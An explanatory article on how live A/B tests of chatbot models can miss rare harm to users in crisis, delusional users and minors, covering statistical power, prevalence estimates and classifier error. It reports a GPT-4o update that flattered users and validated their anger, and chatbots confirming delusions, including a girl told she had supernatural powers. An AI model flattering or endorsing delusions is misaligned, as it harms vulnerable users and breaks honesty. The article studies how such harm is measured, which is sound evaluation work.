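# Detecting rare harm to vulnerable users in live tests of chatbot models

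## What does a live test of a chatbot model measure?

A live test, more commonly called an A/B test, is an experiment on a product's actual users. The developer randomly gives some users a new version, leaves the others with the current one, and compares what happens in the two groups. It is also called a split test, bucket test or randomized controlled experiment. Companies such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on the subject (2020).

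Chatbot developers use live tests to help decide whether to release a new version of a model, called the candidate model. They usually compare averages over all users in the test, who include people in a suicidal crisis, people prone to delusions, and children. If these people are a very small share of users, a candidate model can raise the average rating while treating some of them worse. Whether the developer would notice depends on what the test measures and how many of these people it happens to include.

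### Random assignment and the average effect

Comparing people who use a feature with people who do not is a poor way to learn what the feature does. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give an example from Microsoft Office 365, where users who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users encounter more of both and also cancel less. A chatbot developer who offered a new model as an option and compared the people who chose it with those who did not would have the same problem, since people who switch early may be lonelier, younger or more technically minded.

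Random assignment deals with this by taking the choice away from the user. Software randomly assigns each person to a group and keeps them in it on every visit. The assignment doesn't depend on age, mood, habits or anything else about the user, so the two groups differ only by chance, even in traits that nobody has recorded. If both groups use the product over the same days and only the model differs, a gap in outcomes too large to put down to chance is evidence that the model caused it. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, call tests on humans "correct by design" for this reason, and consider tests that replace the humans with simulated responses from a language model correct only by assumption.

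A Microsoft report, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), describes live tests of a coding assistant. For each test, the company drew a small random fraction of eligible users and split them equally between the conditions. Most tests ran for at least seven days to reduce the effect of differences between weekdays and weekends. The teams also checked that each group had its intended share of users, because a mismatch suggests an error in the assignment or the data.

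The main result of such a test is the average effect, the difference in mean outcome between the two groups:

average effect = (mean outcome with the candidate model) − (mean outcome with the current model)

For a yes-or-no outcome, the mean is the share of users for whom the answer is yes. Each person uses only one of the two models during the test, so nobody observes the effect on any individual. An average effect of one percentage point could come from a slight gain for everyone, or from a larger gain for most users and a serious loss for a few. Randomization supports the causal claim about the average. To learn about the users who may be harmed, the developer has to calculate the difference in means between the two models among those users alone, which is called a subgroup effect.

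### False alarms, missed detections and uncertainty

In an invented example, a developer puts 10,000 users in each group and records whether each user gives at least one thumbs-up during a week. 2,000 users (20%) do so with the current model, and 2,160 (21.6%) with the candidate model. The average effect is 1.6 percentage points, and the developer wants to know whether the candidate model caused this difference or whether it arose by chance from how users were assigned to groups.

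Two groups using identical models would almost never produce the same count, so analysts set a threshold in advance. By the usual convention, a difference counts as statistically significant only if chance alone would produce one at least that large in no more than 5% of tests of identical models. That 5% is the false alarm rate. Developers can check it with A/A tests, in which both groups receive the same version. About one in twenty of these tests should come out significant. In *Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them*, Jeunen, Pokharna and colleagues (2024) counted false alarms in A/A tests at the video platform ShareChat. They also counted missed detections, real differences that did not reach the threshold, in past tests of substantial changes.

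Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. If the candidate model truly raises the thumbs-up share from 20% to 21.6%, a test with 10,000 users in each group has a power of about 80%, a common target. With 1,000 users in each group, the power falls to about 14%, so roughly six in seven such tests would miss the improvement.

A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not significant, because it gives a range of effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. In the larger test, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.7 points. Had the smaller test produced the same percentages (200 users against 216), its interval would run from about −2.0 to +5.2 points. That result would not be significant, because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a loss of two points and a gain of five, so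 the data would not support a developer's claim of "no difference". Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn of this mistake in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, since noise in a small study can hide even a large effect. Microsoft's Copilot teams delay a release when the results are too uncertain to rule out a worsening.

If analysts calculated 95% confidence intervals in a long series of valid tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The 95% is not the probability that one particular interval contains it. A systematic review, *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found that many readers overstate their certainty on this point.

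Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) examine a published test of two web page designs that had 82 visitors in one group and 75 in the other. Three visitors to the old page took the action the site wanted, compared with 12 visitors to the new one, and the publisher announced a 337% improvement. They estimate that the test's power was about 3%. They calculate that even if a third of new designs really work, a significant improvement in a test this weak would be a false alarm 63% of the time. The 5% rate applies only to tests in which there is no difference to find, so it is not the share of a developer's announced successes that are mistakes.

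### Where the live test comes in a release decision

A live test is usually one of several checks. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) described OpenAI's review process days after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that had flattered users and validated their doubts and anger.

Before a candidate model reached any users, OpenAI tested its mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness in offline evaluations, which use stored or written conversations. Experienced staff also talked to the model, in sessions the company informally called "vibe checks", to catch faults that automated scores might miss. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health.

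If the candidate still looked like an improvement, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users in a live test. It judged that test on aggregate data about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI examined the model's answers to questions about suicide in the safety evaluations, while the live test provided evidence about whether users in general liked the model and how much they used it.

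OpenAI committed in the same document to blocking launches over behavior problems even when live tests look good. It has since added a step that replays recent conversations with the candidate model before release, as described in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

Other developers have used similar measures. xAI moved a growing share of its traffic to early versions of Grok 4.1 over two weeks in November 2025 and ran blind comparisons against the previous model. The new model won 64.78% of the time. That figure is useful for predicting popularity, but alone it does not show who preferred the older model, or whether the preferred answers were good for the people who received them.

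### Replies, reactions and later outcomes

Ratings, preferences and usage are all user reactions. A reaction, the reply that prompted it, and what later happens to the user are three different things. For example, a man tells a chatbot that his neighbors are spying on him through the walls. The model's reply may endorse this belief or gently challenge it. He may then press thumbs-up, argue, or come back the next evening. A month later, he may have seen a doctor or confronted the neighbors.

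Developers can learn some of these facts more easily than others. They can grade the reply against a written standard, by hand or with a classifier (an automated system, often a language model, that labels conversations or replies). They can log ratings and return visits automatically. But they usually can't find out what happened a month later unless the user mentions it or agrees to take part in a study.

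There is evidence against relying on users' reactions as a substitute for the other measures. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgments or personal decisions over to the model. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above the overall baseline where the potential for these effects was moderate or severe, and also where the transcript contained signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below the baseline where there were signs that users had acted, or made value judgments, against their own values. These conversations often included expressions of regret.

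This finding has limits. People who rate conversations are not typical of all users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations one at a time, so they could not follow what users did afterwards. Still, a thumbs-up is weak evidence that a conversation did no harm, particularly when the harm is a false belief that the user does not recognize as false.

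Usage is no easier to interpret. Kohavi and Longbotham point out that making a search engine worse forces people to issue more queries, which looks like success in the short run. More time spent with a chatbot could mean that the model is useful or that the user has become dependent on it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined mental and social outcomes directly in a monthlong study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported for The New York Times that the participants who used the chatbot most fared worst on average. This correlation is open to the same objection as the Office crashes, because people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more. Still, it suggests that a rise in usage should not count as a benefit without further evidence.

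The choice of measure also affects how much a small test can establish. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a live test of a conversational assistant with groups of 1,328 and 1,346 users. The share of replies offering to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of 5.8 to 8.1 points. The rate at which users solved their problem themselves rose by 5.1 points, with an interval of −2 to +12. At that stage, the developer could be confident that the new assistant replied differently, but not that users were better off.

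### Three ways to miss harm

A live test can miss harm to a small group because nobody measures the harm, because the developer measures it but averages it with results from other users, or because the test contains too few cases. More than one of these problems can apply, but they need different remedies.

In April 2025, OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree. The company later acknowledged that its live tests lacked the right signals to show the problem in enough detail. In a less serious case, Microsoft's coding model sometimes wrote the correct code but inserted it a line or more away from where it belonged. Staff noticed this while using the model themselves, but neither the offline benchmarks nor the live tests had captured it. Adding users to a test does not reveal such a fault unless someone defines it and starts recording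 it.

Averaging hides harm that is in the data. Kohavi and Longbotham mention a change to a website that works in most browsers but fails in an old version of Internet Explorer, so the site may become unusable for a minority while the overall figures look healthy. The rarer the affected group, the less it changes the average. Suppose that 0.07% of weekly users are at risk, meaning here that their conversations show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal intent, and that 20% of them used to give a thumbs-up but none do with the candidate model. The thumbs-up share over all users would fall by 0.014 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the 1.6-point gain in the earlier example. A developer could find this drop only by looking at the at-risk users separately.

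Looking at at-risk users separately may still not be enough. A group of 10,000 users would contain about seven of them. An undesired response is one that breaks the developer's written standard for sensitive conversations. If the current model gave such a response to 10% of at-risk users (an illustrative figure), the expected number of affected users would be 0.7. With a candidate model that doubled the rate, it would be 1.4, and about one test in four would still contain no undesired responses.

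## How common are users in crisis, delusional users and minors?

The estimate of about seven at-risk users in a group of 10,000 is based on a figure OpenAI published in October 2025, after examining a sample of ChatGPT conversations for signs of mental health emergencies. Anthropic has since done a similar study of Claude conversations. The two companies counted different things, and neither count directly measures how many people a worse model could harm in a live test.

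### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages that show a given sign. It can differ several-fold depending on which of these is counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates prevalence for three categories, as a share of users active in a given week and of messages. The table converts the user shares into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users, as Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* did when the estimates came out.

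| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows add up to 2.96 million people, but the categories overlap and OpenAI did not publish by how much, so the true total could be as low as 1.2 million. The figure of seven users in 10,000 covers only psychosis and mania. Including suicidal intent raises the share to between 0.15% and 0.22% of weekly users, or 15 to 22 in every 10,000, which is still very few.

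The shares of messages are lower than the shares of users because much of what at-risk users write is ordinary. If users with signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show such a sign. If they sent more, the proportion would be lower. On average, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 randomly drawn messages to find one with such a sign, or a week of messages from each of about 1,400 randomly drawn users to find one such user.

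A few people can also account for a great many messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people whose delusional beliefs had grown in conversation with a chatbot. The histories contain about 391,000 messages, or more than 20,000 per person. The median conversation had 14 messages but the mean was about 82, so some conversations must have been far longer than most. These people would add only 19 to a count of users, however much they wrote. The study includes only people who had this experience, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

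OpenAI called its estimates an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. One reason is that the classifiers that look for such rare conversations make errors. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the company analyzed its sample after the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which pushed back against delusional thinking more than its predecessor did. In the spring, when more flattering versions of GPT-4o were in use, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Without an estimate from those months, it is impossible to tell whether those versions raised the number of users with signs of psychosis.

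More recent estimates are hard to find. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. In November, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still used the 0.15% figure from a year earlier. By then ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. If that is a weekly count and the shares have not changed, about 840,000 people a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the shares may well have changed, since both the users and the models are different.

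### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Besides the rated conversations described earlier, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest on several scales, each with four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe).

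One of these scales, reality distortion potential, measures how far the replies could lead the user to form false beliefs. A reply that flatters the user or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected counts as mild, while one that confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information counts as severe. Another scale rates the user's vulnerability, and its severe level includes people in an acute crisis or in imminent danger. Where the potential for distortion was moderate or severe, Opus also looked for signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, which let the researchers study common patterns while protecting users' privacy.

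Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million. Severe vulnerability appeared in roughly one in 300, or about 5,000. Opus found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. The interval is narrow because the sample is so large, but it accounts only for sampling error, not for grading mistakes or for users who came to believe something false without showing it in that conversation. Because such users are missed, Sharma and colleagues consider 0.048% a likely lower bound. They also calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential if the 0.076% rate held.

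The vulnerability figure depends heavily on which severity levels are counted. The groups that the researchers summarized included 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability, about 2% of the total and six times the share for severe cases alone. The scale is also much broader than OpenAI's categories because it includes bereavement, domestic abuse, housing loss and financial collapse. Most conversations at the moderate and severe levels did not explicitly mention self-harm.

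These conversations are concentrated in personal topics. Besides reality distortion, Sharma and colleagues graded the risk of users handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to the chatbot. At least one of these three risks was moderate or severe in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and wellness or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of all conversations.

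Among the conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Personal topics became more common over the same period, but the rates within those topics also rose, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Sharma and colleagues could not identify the cause. New models may have contributed, users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have started rating conversations. A developer planning a test shouldn't assume that last year's prevalence still holds.

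### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% measure different things, so their closeness is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users whose messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever ChatGPT replied. Anthropic counted conversations in which Claude's replies could seriously distort someone's beliefs, whether or not that person was ill. A man in a psychotic episode who received a careful answer would therefore appear only in OpenAI's count.

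The units also differ, and neither company has published the information needed to convert one to the other. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and eight of the 10,000 conversations are worrying. The share of worrying conversations is 0.08%, but the share of users affected could be anywhere from 0.1%, if one person had all eight, to 0.8%, if eight people had one each. Sharma and colleagues could not tell how many different people had the conversations they found.

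Two companies that used the same unit and definitions could still get different results because people use their products differently. In an invented example, two chatbots each give worrying replies in 8% of conversations about relationships and 0.5% of all others. If relationships account for 5% of conversations with one chatbot and 20% with the other, their overall rates would be about 0.9% and 2%. Sharma and colleagues expect prevalence to vary substantially between developers because their models behave differently and attract different users. Neither company's figures can therefore serve as estimates for Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or Character.AI. A companion app, which people use mainly for personal conversation, could have much higher rates than a general assistant.

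Estimates of how common sensitive conversations are can depend heavily on the definition used. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied two definitions of a mental health conversation to the same 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations. The narrow definition required a real, identifiable person who was explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 1,317 conversations (0.21%) met it. The broad definition required only that mental health came up, even in passing, and 30,394 (4.90%) met it, 23 times as many. The data and the classifier were the same, so the difference comes from the definitions. Neither percentage is a good estimate for all ChatGPT users, because conversations in a public dataset may not be typical. McBain and colleagues recommend that developers report crisis conversations,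 clinical help-seeking and general emotional conversations separately.

### How many users are minors?

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many minors use ChatGPT, or what share of its users they are. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reports that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026. It found that teens spent less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch (Reuters, in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Even 2% may be a lot of children. If minors made up 5% of 1.2 billion users (an invented share), there would be 60 million of them, and 2% would be 1.2 million.

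Some teenagers state their age when they sign up. For other accounts, OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether the user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the model's inputs, including how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use over time, and the user's stated age. When OpenAI is unsure, it applies the protections for minors, which adults can have removed by confirming their age with a selfie. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users in a separate teen version if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

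The number of accounts in the teen version would be an unreliable count of minors. Treating doubtful cases as minors is a sensible precaution, since an unnecessary restriction usually harms an adult less than a missing safeguard could harm a child, but it places some adults in the teen version. The count also leaves out minors who gave a false age and whose habits resemble an adult's. OpenAI's description of age prediction includes no error rate, so outsiders can't correct for either mistake.

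Minors may far outnumber users in crisis in a live test. If 5% of users were minors, a figure invented for illustration, a group of 10,000 users would include 500 minors. But if 0.15% of those minors showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the expected number of such minors would be less than one.

Surveys suggest that many young people discuss their mental health with chatbots. In the US survey reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had at some point asked a chatbot for mental health advice. About a sixth of them, or around 3% of the age group, did so at least weekly. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17, in which 25% reported using chatbots for mental health support. These percentages are far higher than OpenAI's, but most of these young people were probably not in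 crisis. The percentages also don't show what share of a chatbot's users are young, because the surveys covered only young people.

Aquilina describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department with insomnia, confusion, hallucinations and delusions of grandeur. After confiscating her phone, her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, and her doctors investigated physical causes extensively, so the case does not establish that the chatbot made her ill. But she was both a minor and delusional, so separate counts of the two groups would include her twice.

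### Population and clinical evidence

Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They were particularly worried about people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5% to 15% of the population, according to some studies. If the same share applies to ChatGPT's users, that would be 40 to 120 million of its 800 million weekly users in 2025. A live test of 10,000 users would include 500 to 1,500 such people.

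This is consistent with the 0.07% figure, because the clinicians were describing a lasting tendency, while OpenAI was counting people who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week. Many people with the tendency may never have a psychotic episode, but a candidate model that readily endorses strange ideas could harm some who had shown no earlier sign of trouble. In a live test, the harm might then appear as more users with signs of psychosis, as well as worse replies to users who already had them. In groups of 10,000, even a doubling from seven such users to 14 could easily be due to chance.

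The gap is similar for suicide. Platformer cites a figure of 12.6% for the share of Americans aged 18 to 25 who had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, which is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%. Part of the difference is that the American figure covers a year and OpenAI's covers a week. Over a year, the 0.15% would add up to 7.8% of a stable user base if they were different people every week, but would stay at 0.15% if they were always the same people. The annual figure is somewhere in between, and OpenAI's estimates do not narrow the range. OpenAI also looked for explicit signs of planning or intent, which is a stricter standard than serious thoughts, and not everyone who has such thoughts mentions them to a chatbot. Young Americans are also not typical of ChatGPT's worldwide users.

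Medical records provide evidence about people ill enough to need treatment. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and kept 73 after reading the notes. In 28 of these cases, chatbot use had apparently worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the remaining 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

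The 28 patients were 0.013% of those who had received mental health care. Bergson and colleagues write that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimates, but the agreement means little because they counted patients over more than three years, while OpenAI counted users and messages in a typical week. Their denominator also includes patients treated for any mental health problem, most of whom presumably had no psychosis, so the share would be higher among patients with a psychotic disorder.

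The search probably also missed cases, because it could find only those in which a clinician had learned about the chatbot and written it down. In the survey of Americans aged 12 to 21, 63.3% of those who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had not told anyone. But Bergson and colleagues worked from clinicians' notes and did not have the conversations, so they couldn't check whether the chatbot had made a patient worse.

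For a developer, the most useful finding may be that 17 of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode. Most of the 28 had received psychiatric treatment before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital, but a developer would not normally know that. Calculating a subgroup effect only for users with earlier signs of psychosis in their conversations could therefore leave out many of the people whom a worse model would harm.

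## How accurate are counts of such rare conversations?

Nobody can read enough conversations to count at-risk users by hand, so developers use classifiers. When only 0.07% of users are at risk, even an excellent classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections. These errors distort estimates of prevalence and can make one model look safer than another when it isn't.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

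Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of at-risk users whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of all other users whom it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged users who are at risk, and it depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how rare at-risk users are.

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% (both invented), and that 0.07% of a million users are at risk.

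| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk users | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Other users | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| All users | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier flags 0.163% of users, more than twice the true share, and only 39% of its flags are correct. In a clinic where half the patients were at risk, 99.9% of its flags would be correct.

For rare cases, small changes in specificity matter far more than small changes in sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the flagged share would fall only from 0.163% to 0.156%. If specificity fell to 99.8%, it would rise to 0.263%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles this problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest writes its classifier's instructions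 to keep false positives as low as possible while still finding an acceptable share of violations. False positives inflate estimates of rare violations, so staff treat a sudden rise as suspect until they have labeled the same items again and experts have checked the most influential ones.

OpenAI says in a footnote to its prevalence estimates that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But the announcement doesn't give the sensitivity or specificity of OpenAI's classifiers, or explain whether the company corrected the 0.07% estimate for their errors. If 0.07% were the uncorrected flagged share, the true prevalence would be about 0.02% for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.95%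 specificity, but about 0.12% for one with 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity.

High specificity is harder to achieve for users than for messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, and a developer counts a user as at risk after one flagged message. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 50 ordinary messages in a week has about a 0.5% chance of being wrongly flagged, seven times the true prevalence. The developer could require several flagged messages, but would then miss more people who mention a crisis only once.

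### Correcting the count

A developer who knows a classifier's error rates can work backwards from the flagged share to the true prevalence. The flagged share is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

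corrected prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.00163 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.00063 / 0.899, which recovers the true 0.07%.

The correction works only if the assumed error rates are right. Suppose the true specificity is 99.95%, but the developer assumes 99.9%. The classifier then flags 0.113% of users, and the corrected estimate falls to about 0.014%, a fifth of the true rate. If the true specificity were 99.99%, the estimate would be negative. The developer would recognize a negative estimate as an error, but might not notice that 0.014% is wrong because it is plausible.

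To measure specificity, people have to check a sample of users who are not at risk and count how many the classifier flags. In the example, a sample of 15,000 such users would contain about 15 false flags, enough to estimate the false positive rate only to within about 0.05 percentage points. The corrected prevalence could then be anywhere from about 0.014% to 0.126%, even if everything else were known exactly. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points would take roughly 380,000 users.

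*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but the standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with anything from zero to almost 10%. Most of this uncertainty arose because the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

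Many published corrections leave this uncertainty out. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, criticized the usual use of the method in COVID-19 surveys for treating a test's accuracy as known. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, address the problem for language models that grade other models' answers, often called judges. The variance behind their confidence interval is approximately:

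variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share among n cases, θ is the corrected prevalence, and se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ true positives and m₀ true negatives labeled by people. At a prevalence of 0.07%, uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters because it is multiplied by θ², which is about one two-millionth. Uncertainty about specificity counts almost in full because (1 − θ)² is close to 1. Most of the human labels should therefore go to negatives, which is how Dobi and colleagues plan their labeling.

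An alternative is to correct the count only within a group where cases are common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) describes a search for mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. Such mentions were so rare, near one report in a thousand, that a correction across all the reports would have been meaningless. The researchers instead corrected the count among reports that had passed a first filter, 78.2% of which were true cases. A chatbot developer could do the same with conversations selected by a broad first filter, but would need to check separately for cases the filter missed.

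Low sensitivity is a greater problem when a classifier finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a company's automated customer conversations. It flagged none in one set of conversations where people had found defects. A rate of zero from such a judge is weak evidence of safety, and multiplying it by a correction factor still gives zero.

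Anthropic's validation of its classifiers also leaves the accuracy of its counts of rare conversations uncertain. Sharma and colleagues report that their first filter kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, and that over 95% of the final model's grades were within one severity level of a human's. But an error of one level can greatly change the count for a rare category. They had about 26,000 conversations with moderate vulnerability and 5,000 with severe vulnerability, so moving one in ten of the moderate cases up a level would increase the severe count by about half.

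### How often do clinicians agree?

These corrections assume that human labels are correct, but clinicians often disagree about whether a reply is acceptable. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 model responses for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each labeled a random half of the responses undesirable, they would agree 50% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 71% to 77% would then be about 0.42 to 0.54.

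In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) reported better agreement using detailed criteria. Two people answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of 64 replies to simulated users with psychosis, such as whether the reply validated a delusion. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.80. Three language-model judges' agreement with the two people's consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75.

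For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, many with users at risk of suicide, and their agreement was 0.77. In the most common disagreement between two clinicians, one rated the chatbot's behavior as best practice and the other rated it as potentially very harmful. The language-model judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, but they caught only 77% to 85% of the behavior that the consensus rated as potentially very harmful.

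Three psychiatrists did much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). They rated 360 replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. Depending on the scale, only 9% to 30% of the variation in individual ratings reflected real differences between the replies. Disagreement was particularly high for replies about suicide, self-harm and psychosis. Interviews suggested that each psychiatrist was consistently applying a different standard. One gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, so averaging their ratings would produce a standard that neither holds.

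Specific yes-or-no questions probably explain some of the better results elsewhere, but raters can agree on a standard that is wrong. Reese and colleagues mark a reply down if it challenges a delusion at any point. In OpenAI's published example of a good reply, the chatbot tells a frightened user that no aircraft or outside force can steal their thoughts. One group of experts could therefore mark down a reply that another group considers exemplary.

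Even the wording of a standard can change the results. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), rewriting the policy that judges applied changed the verdict between pass and fail for 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers, changed up to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. A developer that revises its standard or replaces its judge should therefore regrade the old replies before comparing them with new ones.

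### How label errors affect a comparison of two models

If a classifier has the same error rates for both models, the measured difference between them is smaller than the true one. Suppose the current model gives an undesired response to 10% of at-risk users and the candidate model to 20%. A classifier that catches 80% of undesired responses (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of acceptable ones (its specificity) would measure rates of 12.5% and 20%. The measured difference is 7.5 points instead of 10, because it equals the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.75.

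Errors in finding at-risk users further shrink the measured difference between the two models. In the earlier example, only 39% of flagged users were really at risk. If the models treat everyone else equally well, the difference among flagged users is 3.9 points, and errors in classifying replies reduce it to about 2.9. A test that already had too few cases must therefore detect a difference less than a third as large as the true one.

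Classifier errors that differ between the models are more dangerous because they can reverse a result. Suppose the candidate model does worse, with undesired responses to 13% of at-risk users instead of 10%, but writes in a warmer style that the classifier tends to rate as acceptable. The classifier still catches 80% of the candidate's undesired responses, but now correctly passes 98% of its acceptable ones. The measured rates would be 12.1% for the candidate and 12.5% for the current model, so the more harmful model would look slightly safer. Adding more users would only make the developer more confident in this wrong result.

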